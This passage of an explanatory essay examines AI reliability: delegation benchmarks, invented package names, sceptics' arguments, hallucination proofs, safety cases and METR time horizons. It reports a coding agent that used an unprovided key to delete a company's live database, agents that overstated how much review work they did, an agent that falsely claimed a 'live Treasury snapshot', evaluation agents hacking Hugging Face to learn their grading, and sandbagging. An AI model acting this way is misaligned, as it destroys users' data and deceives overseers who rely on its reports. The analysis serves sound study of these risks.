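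The losses also depended on the test conditions. In a separate experiment, GPT 5.4 finished with a score of 91 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60 on documents of about 10,000. Removing the irrelevant files from the main test raised its score from 71.5 to 77.8. A mixture of edits left scores at least 20 points lower than repeating one edit ten times. When the test was extended to 100 interactions, GPT 5.4's score fell below 60, with no sign that the damage would stop.

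Giving four GPT models basic tools to read files, write files and run code lowered their final scores by an average of 6 points. The models often wrote out whole files again instead of using a few lines of code to make a small, exact change. GPT 4.1 used code for 10% of its edits, and GPT 5.4 for 45%. GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.2 each lost about 3 points from having tools, compared with about 9 for GPT 4.1, so better models may eventually benefit from tools.

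### What the test leaves out, and what newer models do

The paper attracted enough attention that Microsoft Research published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test in which nobody checks the work between steps, and points out that the test doesn't measure whether users got what they wanted. It adds that the tools used in the test were not comparable to a commercial system built for a particular job, and that such systems can reduce the damage by checking their own output. These caveats make the 25% figure less applicable to an office where someone reviews each edit, but they matter less for people who delegate work because they don't have time to review it.

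Automatic checking can also do harm. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes experiments in which a separate component, Jev, took over some of an agent's decisions, including whether a finished answer was acceptable. On a set of spreadsheet tasks, this raised the success rate of the small model GPT-5.4 mini from 60% to 66% but lowered that of the much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol from 88% to 81%. The other four models also did worse. In one task Jev rightly rejected a cell that contained an uncalculated formula, but in another it rejected a spreadsheet because of cells that GPT-6.1 Sol had left blank on purpose.

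Scores on DELEGATE-52 have risen quickly, from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, two versions that Laban and colleagues put 16 months apart. The documents, edits and scoring were the same for both, so this is much better evidence of improvement than most tests of summarising provide. Nobody appears to have published scores for models released since, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.1 Sol's 88% on spreadsheets is encouraging, but it measures success on separate tasks and can't be converted into a score after 20 edits.

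Other tests from the second half of 2026 found that agents still struggled with long tasks. *DocOps* (2026) tested agents on documents in their original file formats, and their performance fell substantially as tasks required them to keep track of more steps. Common failures included losing track of the document's overall state and damaging its structure.

A user can also cause the damage by insisting on something false. In a test from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a finance worker tells an agent that the approved dollar-to-euro rate has moved from 0.92 to 0.88 and asks it to correct the company's file. According to the company's records, 0.92 is the approved rate for the period, and only an external Treasury feed can show a later change. Without confirming the new rate, GPT-5.6-Sol passed the edit straight to a second agent, checked that the file now contained 0.88, and told the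 user that the file matched the "live Treasury snapshot". The model made destructive corrections of this general kind in 35% of its runs. The original file was right, so a better memory for facts or a more careful editing procedure would not have prevented the error.

Agents' reports on their own work are not a dependable safeguard either. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents large collections of files to review. One contained 519 documents from a software team, with a few serious problems hidden among them, such as a backup job that reported success while failing. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable left 128 reviews incomplete, and in 87 of those (68%) they explicitly claimed to have done more than they had. When a review was incomplete, a user who relied on the agent's closing message would usually not have learned that files remained unread.

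### Invented software packages

Programmers usually download packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, from public registries that anyone can add to. When a model writes a program, it sometimes names a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can then register a malicious package under that name, and anyone who follows the model's instructions will install it.

Spracklen et al. measured what share of the software packages mentioned by 16 models from 2023 and 2024 did not exist. The commercial models averaged 5.2%, and the best of them, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.6%. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) used the same programming questions to test five newer models and found rates between 3.6% and 5.0% across nearly 200,000 answers.

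The apparent lack of progress at the top over two years may reflect the choice of models, since most of the newer ones were not their makers' best. Churilov tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, the last with its reasoning set to the minimum to save money. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had stronger models available when the test ran in April 2026. Larger models didn't always do better, since the small Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of the five. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and use, clearly improved. They averaged 21.7% in the earlier study, while DeepSeek V3.2, the only one in the new test, was at 4.8%.

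Some of the model errors counted in earlier versions of Churilov's paper were errors in the test. The lists of real packages were out of date, and Python code sometimes uses a different name for a package than the registry does. Checking every name against the live registries lowered each model's measured error rate by about a fifth.

All five models invented package names more often in Python than in JavaScript. Yet Python was the only field in which most models could edit files without damaging them. An editing test gives the model the code, but to name a suitable package, the model has to recall it. Skill at Python therefore includes at least two abilities, and a model can be much better at one than the other.

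A model with access to the package registry could catch most invented names by looking them up. The check would fail only if someone had already registered the name. That happened to only about 1% of the invented names within six months, but 104 names appeared in the output of all five models, so an attacker could reach users of several companies' models with one package. At least 23 of the names that models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

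### When models only have to read the data

Unsupported statements were much rarer in a test of data analysis called DDR-Bench. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hunt Instead of Wait*, gave models a large database and tools to search it, but no question to answer, so the models had to decide what to look for and report what they found. The databases covered hospital patients, people wearing activity trackers, and American companies' annual accounts. In a sample of 1,850 findings, the average share containing an unsupported statement ranged from 0.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 5.7% for Qwen3-Next, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 4.1%.

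These rates use an unusually narrow definition. Liu and colleagues were testing whether models repeated memorised information, so they counted only true statements that the model could not have worked out from the data. In some cases, a search returned only part of a patient's list of medicines, and the model added others that doctors commonly give for the same condition. The counted additions were correct, but the same guess might be wrong for another patient.

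A separate analysis of failures covered false conclusions drawn from the data. Some models mistook a downward trend for an upward one, and stronger models often claimed causes that the data did not support. The most common problem was that models missed facts. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, found 47.7% of the facts on the researchers' checklist of what a good analyst could discover. Of 206 failures the researchers examined by hand, 58% came from not searching widely or deeply enough.

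The rates are probably low partly because the models didn't have to answer questions. A model that chooses what to report can leave out whatever it hasn't found, while a model asked a question is expected to answer even if the documents don't contain the answer. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) tested this second situation with artificial documents, such as leases, generated from a database so that every correct answer was known in advance. Models that were good at finding facts in the documents sometimes still made up facts that weren't there, and a few did so more than 70% of the time under some conditions.

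### A deleted company database

The tests above use copies of files, so their failures harm no one. On April 24, 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car-rental businesses. Most of what is known about the incident comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

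The agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. According to Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. It could have stopped and asked for help, but it searched the company's code and found an access key for Railway, the firm that hosted PocketOS's data, as a timeline by the news site Botcrawl shows. The key was in a file unrelated to the task and gave much more access than PocketOS had realised.

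The agent then used the key to delete a storage volume, apparently to clear the mismatch. The volume held the live data of PocketOS's customers, and Railway's system also erased the backups stored with it. The deletion took nine seconds, and the outage lasted 30 hours. A report in the AI Incident Database (2026) describes a "happy ending" thanks to Railway's involvement.

The agent made the main mistake, but people had set up the systems in ways that made the damage much worse. PocketOS had left a key with broad permissions where the agent could read it, and Railway's system let one command delete both the data and the backups. If the key had worked only in the staging environment, the same wrong guess would have broken a test system instead.

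Crane later asked the agent to explain what it had done. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the agent replied that it had skipped basic checks and guessed wrongly about which environment the command would affect. This account is plausible, but the model produced it afterwards in response to an angry customer, and it may not describe what actually led to the deletion. If it is accurate, the deletion was a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense, because the agent did not know that it was destroying live data. Its use of a key that nobody had given it for the task is harder to excuse as a mistake.

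The incident is also some evidence against treating such errors as a sign of weakness. A less capable agent would probably have stopped at the credential mismatch, but this one found another way in and operated an outside company's system without help. That ability, combined with a careless guess, took PocketOS offline.

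## The view that such errors show dangerous AI is far off

The agent that deleted PocketOS's data was able as well as careless, which makes it an awkward example for anyone who treats errors as a sign of weakness. There is still a serious case for treating them that way:

1. Language models make things up because of how they work. They produce likely text and do not check it against an understanding of the world, so making them bigger will not get rid of the errors.
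2. To cause a catastrophe, an AI system would have to act dependably for a long time in the open world, where situations are unfamiliar and one mistake can ruin a plan.
3. A system that keeps making errors of this kind cannot act that dependably.
4. So language models, and the agents built on them, are not close to causing a catastrophe.

The best-known sceptics each defend only part of this argument. Yann LeCun argues mainly for the first premise, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus mainly on dependability. Cal Newport reaches a similar conclusion, but his reasoning barely relies on the errors.

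### LeCun: the wrong kind of machine

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. He was Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairs AMI Labs, which is trying to build an alternative to language models. In slides from a September 2025 seminar, quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land, he wrote that language models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." and "are not controllable". He supported this partly with a formula in which a small chance of error at each token compounds over a long answer.

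His broader reason is that language models lack what he calls a world model, a system that predicts how a possible action would change the present state of the world. A machine with a world model can compare the results of several actions before choosing one. An engineer about to delete a storage volume can picture the customers' bookings disappearing and stop to check. LeCun said in April 2026 that almost no current agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this "might be dangerous", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). At Davos in January, he pointed out that AI can pass the bar exam while domestic robots still don't exist (Fortune, 2026).

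LeCun has since qualified some of this. In Seoul in October 2026 he said that AI mostly replays knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software development, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He also said developers can tune language models not to give dangerous answers. That seems inconsistent with "not controllable", unless he means that tuning makes such answers rarer without ruling them out. The exception for software matters more to the argument, because hacking and AI research both consist largely of software work. LeCun's criticism is therefore weakest in the field where a system without a body could do a great deal of damage.

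He also doesn't think human-level AI is necessarily remote. He told the Brown audience that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced they were on a good path to it, though he expects the work to be harder than people think. AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to try to build it. His lack of worry depends on other beliefs, which he set out in Seoul: that an AI takeover is science fiction, that AI will improve gradually across many fields, and that with proper safety standards, developing it is safer than building jet aircraft.

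Recent events have not changed LeCun's mind. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) calls this the most prominent of several such incidents. LeCun has "zero concerns" about them, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He says the agents did what their developers had asked and blames "leaky" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. He may be right that better engineering would have prevented the attack, but his explanation only addresses who was at fault and doesn't change the fact that agents of a kind he considers a dead end broke into another company's systems.

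### Newport: no known path

Newport is a computer scientist at Georgetown University. In his 2025 essay *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he complains that Yudkowsky describes what superintelligent machines would do without explaining how anyone would build them. He compares this to lecturing a bioethics conference on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus before anyone has shown that cloning one is possible. He expects the usual reply to be that an AI slightly smarter than people will build a smarter one, and so on, but he thinks this avoids the technical question.

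In 2025 Newport supported this view by saying that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond simple demonstrations. He could not easily say so now. His 2026 essay *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* describes language-model agents as a common technology that millions of software developers use every day "with minimal issues". His main claim is unchanged. He writes that nobody knows how to create superintelligent machines or whether they are possible, and that if they are, they are "many, many key technical innovations away". Scaling up language models, he writes, "won't be nearly enough". Given how AI companies behave now, he expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

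The Tyrannosaurus comparison is weaker than it seems, because a cloner has to understand each step of the procedure, whereas training a neural network is more like a search. Training can produce abilities that nobody knew how to write down beforehand, such as finding a subtle flaw in a large program. Not knowing how to build dangerous AI is therefore weaker evidence that it is far off than a similar gap in knowledge would be in genetics.

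Narayanan gives a better technical reason to doubt that the search will reach everything. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, he says that AI is much better at tasks where a computer can check the result. AI systems that work on their own successors might therefore make them much faster and cheaper to run but only slightly better at scientific creativity, which nobody knows how to score. He presents his ideas about creativity as hypotheses that still need testing. Even if correct, they would not rule out harm by a system that was superhuman only at checkable work, which includes breaking into computers.

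### Narayanan and Kapoor: reliability as a gate

Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton researchers who also worked on the reliability measures of Rabanser and colleagues, accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. Their argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) is about how much power people will give AI, and how quickly.

Where errors do little harm, a system can learn by failing. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by driving and collecting data, but this took more than two decades because each expansion onto real roads had to wait until the previous one had proved safe enough. Hospitals have reason to be as cautious. Epic, a medical-records company, made a tool for predicting sepsis that used, as one of its inputs,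 whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same caution to screen out dangerous systems. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible". If it takes the order literally, it may break traffic laws or steal, and its owners will shut it down long before anyone considers letting it run something important.

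Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models on two benchmarks, provide the main evidence that reliability is still holding agents back. In his keynote, Narayanan says that over about 24 months of releases, accuracy "shot up dramatically" while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that for now an agent can be general-purpose, automated or trusted with high stakes, but not all three. Safety engineers ask for far more reliability than agents can offer. The strictest grade in one industrial standard requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000, and America's aviation regulator aims for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

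The slow rise in reliability is less damning than it looks, however, because the score counts consistent failure as consistency. A task's score falls from 1 to 0 when a new model succeeds half the time where its predecessor always failed, though most people would call that progress. Similarly, the robustness score compares an agent's accuracy under altered conditions with its accuracy under normal ones, so an agent that solves 10% of tasks in both gets a perfect score. Some of the slowness may therefore come from models starting to succeed at tasks they used to fail completely. The overall score also leaves out how much harm the failures do, which Rabanser and colleagues report separately because an average would hide rare disasters.

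The larger difficulty is that pilot schemes and other checks on adoption do not stop criminals, who can skip them. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, written in 2026. They say their argument from slow adoption applies to jobs, and that misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They are fairly hopeful that defenders will benefit more. Automated tools have been better than people at finding certain software flaws for years, and defenders came to rely on them, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan expect a rough transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

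The gate also did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. *AI as Normal Technology* had located AI's risks mainly in deployment, when people put a system to use, and not in development. The agents in that attack were still being tested, and no customer had decided to trust them. PocketOS is a different sort of exception, because the company trusted its agent only with a test environment, but a stray key let the agent act outside it. Both incidents were far short of a catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the incidents call for better containment and narrower permissions, which they already recommend. But the incidents do weaken the idea that a system must prove itself in small tasks before it gets the chance to do larger damage. Narayanan says the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself.

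### What the inevitability proofs prove

People who think the errors are permanent sometimes cite mathematical proofs that hallucination is inevitable. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, describes two such proofs, one by Mohsin and colleagues, which uses diagonalisation, and one by Xu and colleagues.

Suppose that a computer could list every language model of some general kind (M1, M2, M3 and so on) and every question (Q1, Q2, Q3 and so on), and that all the answers are numbers. Now define a task in which the right answer to Q1 is one more than M1's answer, the right answer to Q2 is one more than M2's, and so on down the diagonal:

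| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1's answer | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| M2's answer | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| M3's answer | 8 | 2 | **5** |
| Right answer | 5 | 3 | 6 |

A computer can work out the right answers by running the models. Yet M1 is wrong about Q1, M2 about Q2, and so on for every model on the list. Retraining does not help, because the retrained model was already on the list and is wrong about its own question.

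The task is contrived, but some natural tasks have the same property. Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A language model is a program, so if it answers yes or no to every such question, some of its answers must be wrong.

The proofs therefore establish that any computable model will fail on some inputs to some well-defined task. Majumdar calls them existence proofs, which show that failure must occur but not how often. They are consistent with one wrong answer in a trillion or one in two. Even if a model fails on infinitely many questions, those could all be questions that nobody ever asks.

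They also count any departure from the right answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". A program can never hallucinate, in the usual sense of the word, if it answers only from a short list of checked facts and declines all other questions. Such a program would not be very useful, but it shows that inventing court cases is not mathematically inevitable. The wide gap between leading models' hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience also suggests this.

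Finally, nothing in the table depends on tokens, training data or neural networks. If M3 were a person who wrote down an answer to every question, that person would fail on Q3 too. So would one of LeCun's world models, which would also run on a computer. Some people believe that human minds escape such limits. One reader who commented on Newport's 2026 essay cited the Lucas–Penrose argument that people can see the truth of statements that a machine with fixed axioms cannot prove. To do this, they would have to know that the axioms are consistent, and experts have been wrong about that. Bertrand Russell showed that Gottlob Frege's system for arithmetic was contradictory.

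Majumdar's own result is more informative about which errors are avoidable. He defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can remove. This is *I*(*X*;*Y*) / *H*(*Y*), where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output *Y* and *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the part that the input *X* removes. Suppose a question has eight equally likely answers, which is three bits of uncertainty, and the wording of the prompt narrows them to two. One bit remains, so the ceiling is two-thirds. Adding a document that identifies the right answer raises the ceiling to 1.

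The ceiling applies to every architecture, so it is no reason to prefer another kind of model. Majumdar also says that extra context can in principle close the whole gap for factual questions, but not for creative writing, where the right output depends partly on taste. In practice, a model given the relevant context can still get the answer wrong. Stephen Aarons gave ChatGPT the trial transcript, and it still invented witnesses.

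The stronger support for the first premise is that the errors have lasted through several generations of models, though they have become rarer in some kinds of work, including factual recall and document editing. Language models will probably always make some mistakes. Whether they will make too many to be dangerous depends on how dependable a dangerous system would have to be, which is the subject of the second premise.

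That premise fits some catastrophes much better than others. A system trying to take control of a country against its developers' wishes might need months of nearly faultless work, but an attacker who needs only one successful break-in does not. Newport compares OpenAI's experiment to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one avoids crashing for long enough to win a contest. He means that the experiment was reckless, but his comparison also shows how unreliable agents can succeed. If 100 agents each have an independent 3% chance of success, there is about a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. Reliability matters more when a failed attempt warns the defenders or the attacker cannot try again.

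### When developers argue from inability

AI developers use a more careful version of this reasoning when they decide whether a model is safe to release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the simplest kind, called an inability argument, developers argue that the model could not cause the harm in question even if it or its user tried.

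To assess the risk that a model will help an amateur shut down a power grid, for example, the developer first works out what the attack would require and picks a step that no attacker could skip, such as finding an unknown flaw in the control software. Testers then set the model an easier version of that step, with good tools, many attempts and perhaps extra training, so that the result is close to the best it can do. If it still fails, the developer infers that it would also fail the real step.

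Everyday errors would add almost nothing to such a case. An invented precedent shows what a model did once in ordinary use, while an inability argument concerns the most it could do under favourable conditions. A model that finds a usable flaw in one attempt out of 50 is very unreliable but still able to find one. The developer must also be confident that the model was trying, because a model that deliberately did badly on the test would invalidate the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor note that leading models have already shown some deception.

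Even a sound inability argument applies only to one model, with the tools available when the testers examined it. As a hypothetical example, if a model scores a tenth of the level that would cause concern, and scores double every four months, its successors will pass that level in just over 13 months. As a real example of how fast a test can go out of date, another of Newport's readers says that leading models scored no more than 2% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 early in 2026 and had solved it by September.

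A developer can argue that a model is unable to do a particular harm only until the model might be able to do it. After that, the developer needs a different argument, such as that safeguards would stop people from misusing the model or that monitoring would catch the model's harmful behavior in time. If anyone can download the model, the first argument has to hold for longer, because the developer can't take the model back when someone finds a better way to use it. The informal claim that AI is too error-prone to be dangerous also holds only for a limited time, but nobody sets a date for rechecking it.

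### Later is not the same as never

If all four steps of the argument were correct, they would show that today's kind of AI system is not close to causing a catastrophe, but not that AI will never cause one. A safety researcher who shares Newport's doubts about language models replied to his 2025 essay by asking which of three things he believed: that superintelligence will never happen, that it is almost certainly more than 20 years away, or that it might or might not arrive within 20 years. The researcher argued that the third view is no reason to stop discussing superintelligence, since people routinely plan 20 years ahead for pensions and infrastructure. If thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and the sceptics among them expected it to take 15 years instead of five, it would be sensible to discuss fences to contain it. In his 2026 essay, Newport allows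 that superintelligence may be impossible, but doesn't claim that it is.

Narayanan and Kapoor are similarly careful. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, which doesn't imply that it is small. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question.

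To conclude that an AI catastrophe is unlikely ever to happen, and not just that it would come later, a sceptic needs a further claim. One option is to claim that no method will ever produce systems capable of catastrophe, which would require an argument about all possible AI and not just language models. The other is to claim that people will keep such systems under control, as LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor believe. Hallucinations do little to support this second claim. If LeCun was right in 2025 that language models "are not controllable", that is reassuring only while they remain too weak to do serious damage, or if developers replace them with something easier to control before they become capable of it.

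## Whether small errors limit how long an AI can work alone

The claim that error-prone systems can't act dependably for long has a mathematical version. LeCun presented it at a debate at New York University in March 2023, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". ("Autoregressive" means writing one token at a time.) Suppose that a model gets each step of a job wrong with probability *e*, that a mistake at one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake at the next, and that the model can never repair a mistake. A job of *n* steps then succeeds with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 1%, the chance of success is about 37% for a job of 100 steps, 13% for 200 steps, and 0.004% for 1,000 steps.

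The same arithmetic applies to people. A bookkeeper who gets 1% of entries wrong would almost never finish a year with correct books if nobody could fix mistakes. Real bookkeepers manage because they reconcile their accounts and correct the errors they find. The argument therefore depends on how small *e* can get and on how well AI systems can correct themselves.

### Turning the formula round

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same assumptions but ask how long a job can be before the chance of finishing it without a mistake falls to some level *s*. If *p* is the step accuracy, meaning the probability of carrying out one step correctly, the number of steps is

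*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

The table applies this formula to four levels of accuracy.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% makes the achievable job ten times as long, even though the improvement looks tiny on a test of single steps. This is the illusion in the paper's title. A model with 99.9% accuracy can do 693 steps if it has to succeed only half the time, but the last column shows that it can do only about 10 if it has to succeed 99% of the time. To do 693 steps with 99% success, a model could make only about one mistake in 69,000 steps.

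Sinha and colleagues then measured how models behave on a long task that needs no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have reached that failure rate until turn 69.

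Accuracy evidently fell as the job went on, and the researchers found part of the reason by rewriting the record of earlier turns. With an error-free record, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. When the researchers put wrong totals into the record, accuracy at turn 100 fell, and it fell further as they added more. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it already had, so old mistakes carried forward don't by themselves explain the drop. Their explanation is that a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake. Making the models bigger did not fix this.

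With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible causes: training that rewards getting the task right, and the removal of earlier reasoning from the record, which lets the model approach each turn afresh. Telling models without reasoning to check their own answers only partly reduced the effect of earlier errors.

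Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could add up at most about six numbers with 80% success, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, managed over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 9,800 steps, and Claude's about one in 1,900.

A spreadsheet would do the same sum without errors, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that real work can go wrong in many more ways. But the models, all language models from the same year, differed enough that it is hard to believe the design itself fixes *e* at a damaging level.

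### Whether mistakes stay made

LeCun's formula, (1 − *e*)ⁿ, treats every mistake as final. A model that reasons in writing often reaches a wrong intermediate answer, detects that it conflicts with something and replaces it. Its chance of being right can therefore rise as it writes more, which is impossible under the formula.

LeCun's argument has a reasonable defence. A model learns to recover from mistakes partly by reading text in which people recover from theirs. Forum arguments contain many examples, but scientific papers usually leave out the mistakes made along the way. A model that makes a mistake in unfamiliar work may therefore have seen few examples of how to recover, and each further mistake takes it further from what it has seen. The running-sum experiment found a similar effect in models without reasoning. If each mistake makes the next more likely, long jobs go worse than the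 formula predicts, because it treats mistakes as independent.

In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, a post on a Stanford website, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but asks whether it describes the systems people actually use. These often include a verifier, a program such as a proof checker that accepts or rejects the AI's work and lets it try again. Miranda proposes an experiment, not yet done, to compare LeCun's formula with a model in which the AI is either on track or off track and, when off track, has some chance of recovering at each step.

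Recovering from errors can make a large difference. Suppose a system goes off track with probability *e* = 1% at each step and, once off, returns with probability *r* at each step. In the long run, it is on track with probability *r* / (*r* + *e*). If *r* is 20%, the system still has about a 95% chance of being on track after 1,000 steps, while LeCun's formula gives 0.004%. Even if *r* is only 1%, the system is on track half the time in the long run.

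A verifier can also stop mistakes from entering the work. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and a perfect verifier allows up to four independent attempts at each step, all four attempts will fail on only one step in 10,000. A 100-step job will then succeed about 99% of the time, compared with 0.003% without the verifier. This is one reason long mathematical proofs and computer programs are easier for AI than their length suggests.

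Other tasks fit the assumption that errors are not repaired quite well. An agent cannot retract an email or a payment, and in DELEGATE-52 a session that received a damaged file had no original to restore it from. How much small errors matter therefore depends on whether something in the process can detect them while they can still be fixed.

### Measuring the length of a job in human time

Real jobs aren't divided into equal steps. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures jobs by how long they take people. It introduced a measure of AI ability based on these times, called the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

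METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how time horizons are measured. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and takes the average time of those who succeed as each task's length. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the agent's success rate at different task lengths. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person. Each task has to be one connected piece of work, so METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

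Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon in March 2025, at 59 minutes. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on a new set of harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR (2026) had earlier reported a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The earlier rate multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, and the newer rate multiplies it by ten.

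The 27 hours is a rough figure. METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its previous set of tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. She attributes this uncertainty to the shortage of very long tasks and the guesswork in estimating how long some of them take people.

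METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

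The same proportional increase in a model's time horizon can also require different amounts of improvement. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one fairly easily, but another tenfold increase, to five hours, requires much more improvement. Recent models' horizons have been doubling in this harder range.

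Horizons are much shorter if the agent has to succeed more often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 59 minutes at 50% success but 15 minutes at 80%. GPT-5's dropped from 2 hours 17 minutes to 25 minutes with the same change, according to METR figures that the forum user tdo (2025) relayed in *tdko's Shortform*. METR found that the 50% and 80% horizons were growing at nearly the same rate, so the 80% horizon was reaching the same lengths some time later. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

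### Do agents have a half-life?

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, noticed that METR's results looked like radioactive decay. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long a person would need. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

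If the model is right, the 50% horizon determines the horizons at higher success rates. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long, which is reasonably close to the 0.25 that METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh as long as the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a seventieth, and each further "nine" of reliability (99.9%, 99.99%) should divide the length by ten. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, agents would reach any given length at 99% success about four years after reaching it at 50%. With the newer doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay would be about 22 months.

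Under the half-life model, the growth in horizons means that the chance of failure per minute fell from about 1.2% (a half-life of 59 minutes) to about 0.04% (a half-life of 27 hours) in 20 months. Someone looking only at accuracy per minute would see it rise from 98.8% to 99.96% and might conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

The model fits people less well. In METR's data, people succeeded on about 50% of tasks lasting an hour and a half. With a constant risk of failure, their success rate would fall to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at recovering from failed parts of a task, or that the figures may mix people of different ability.

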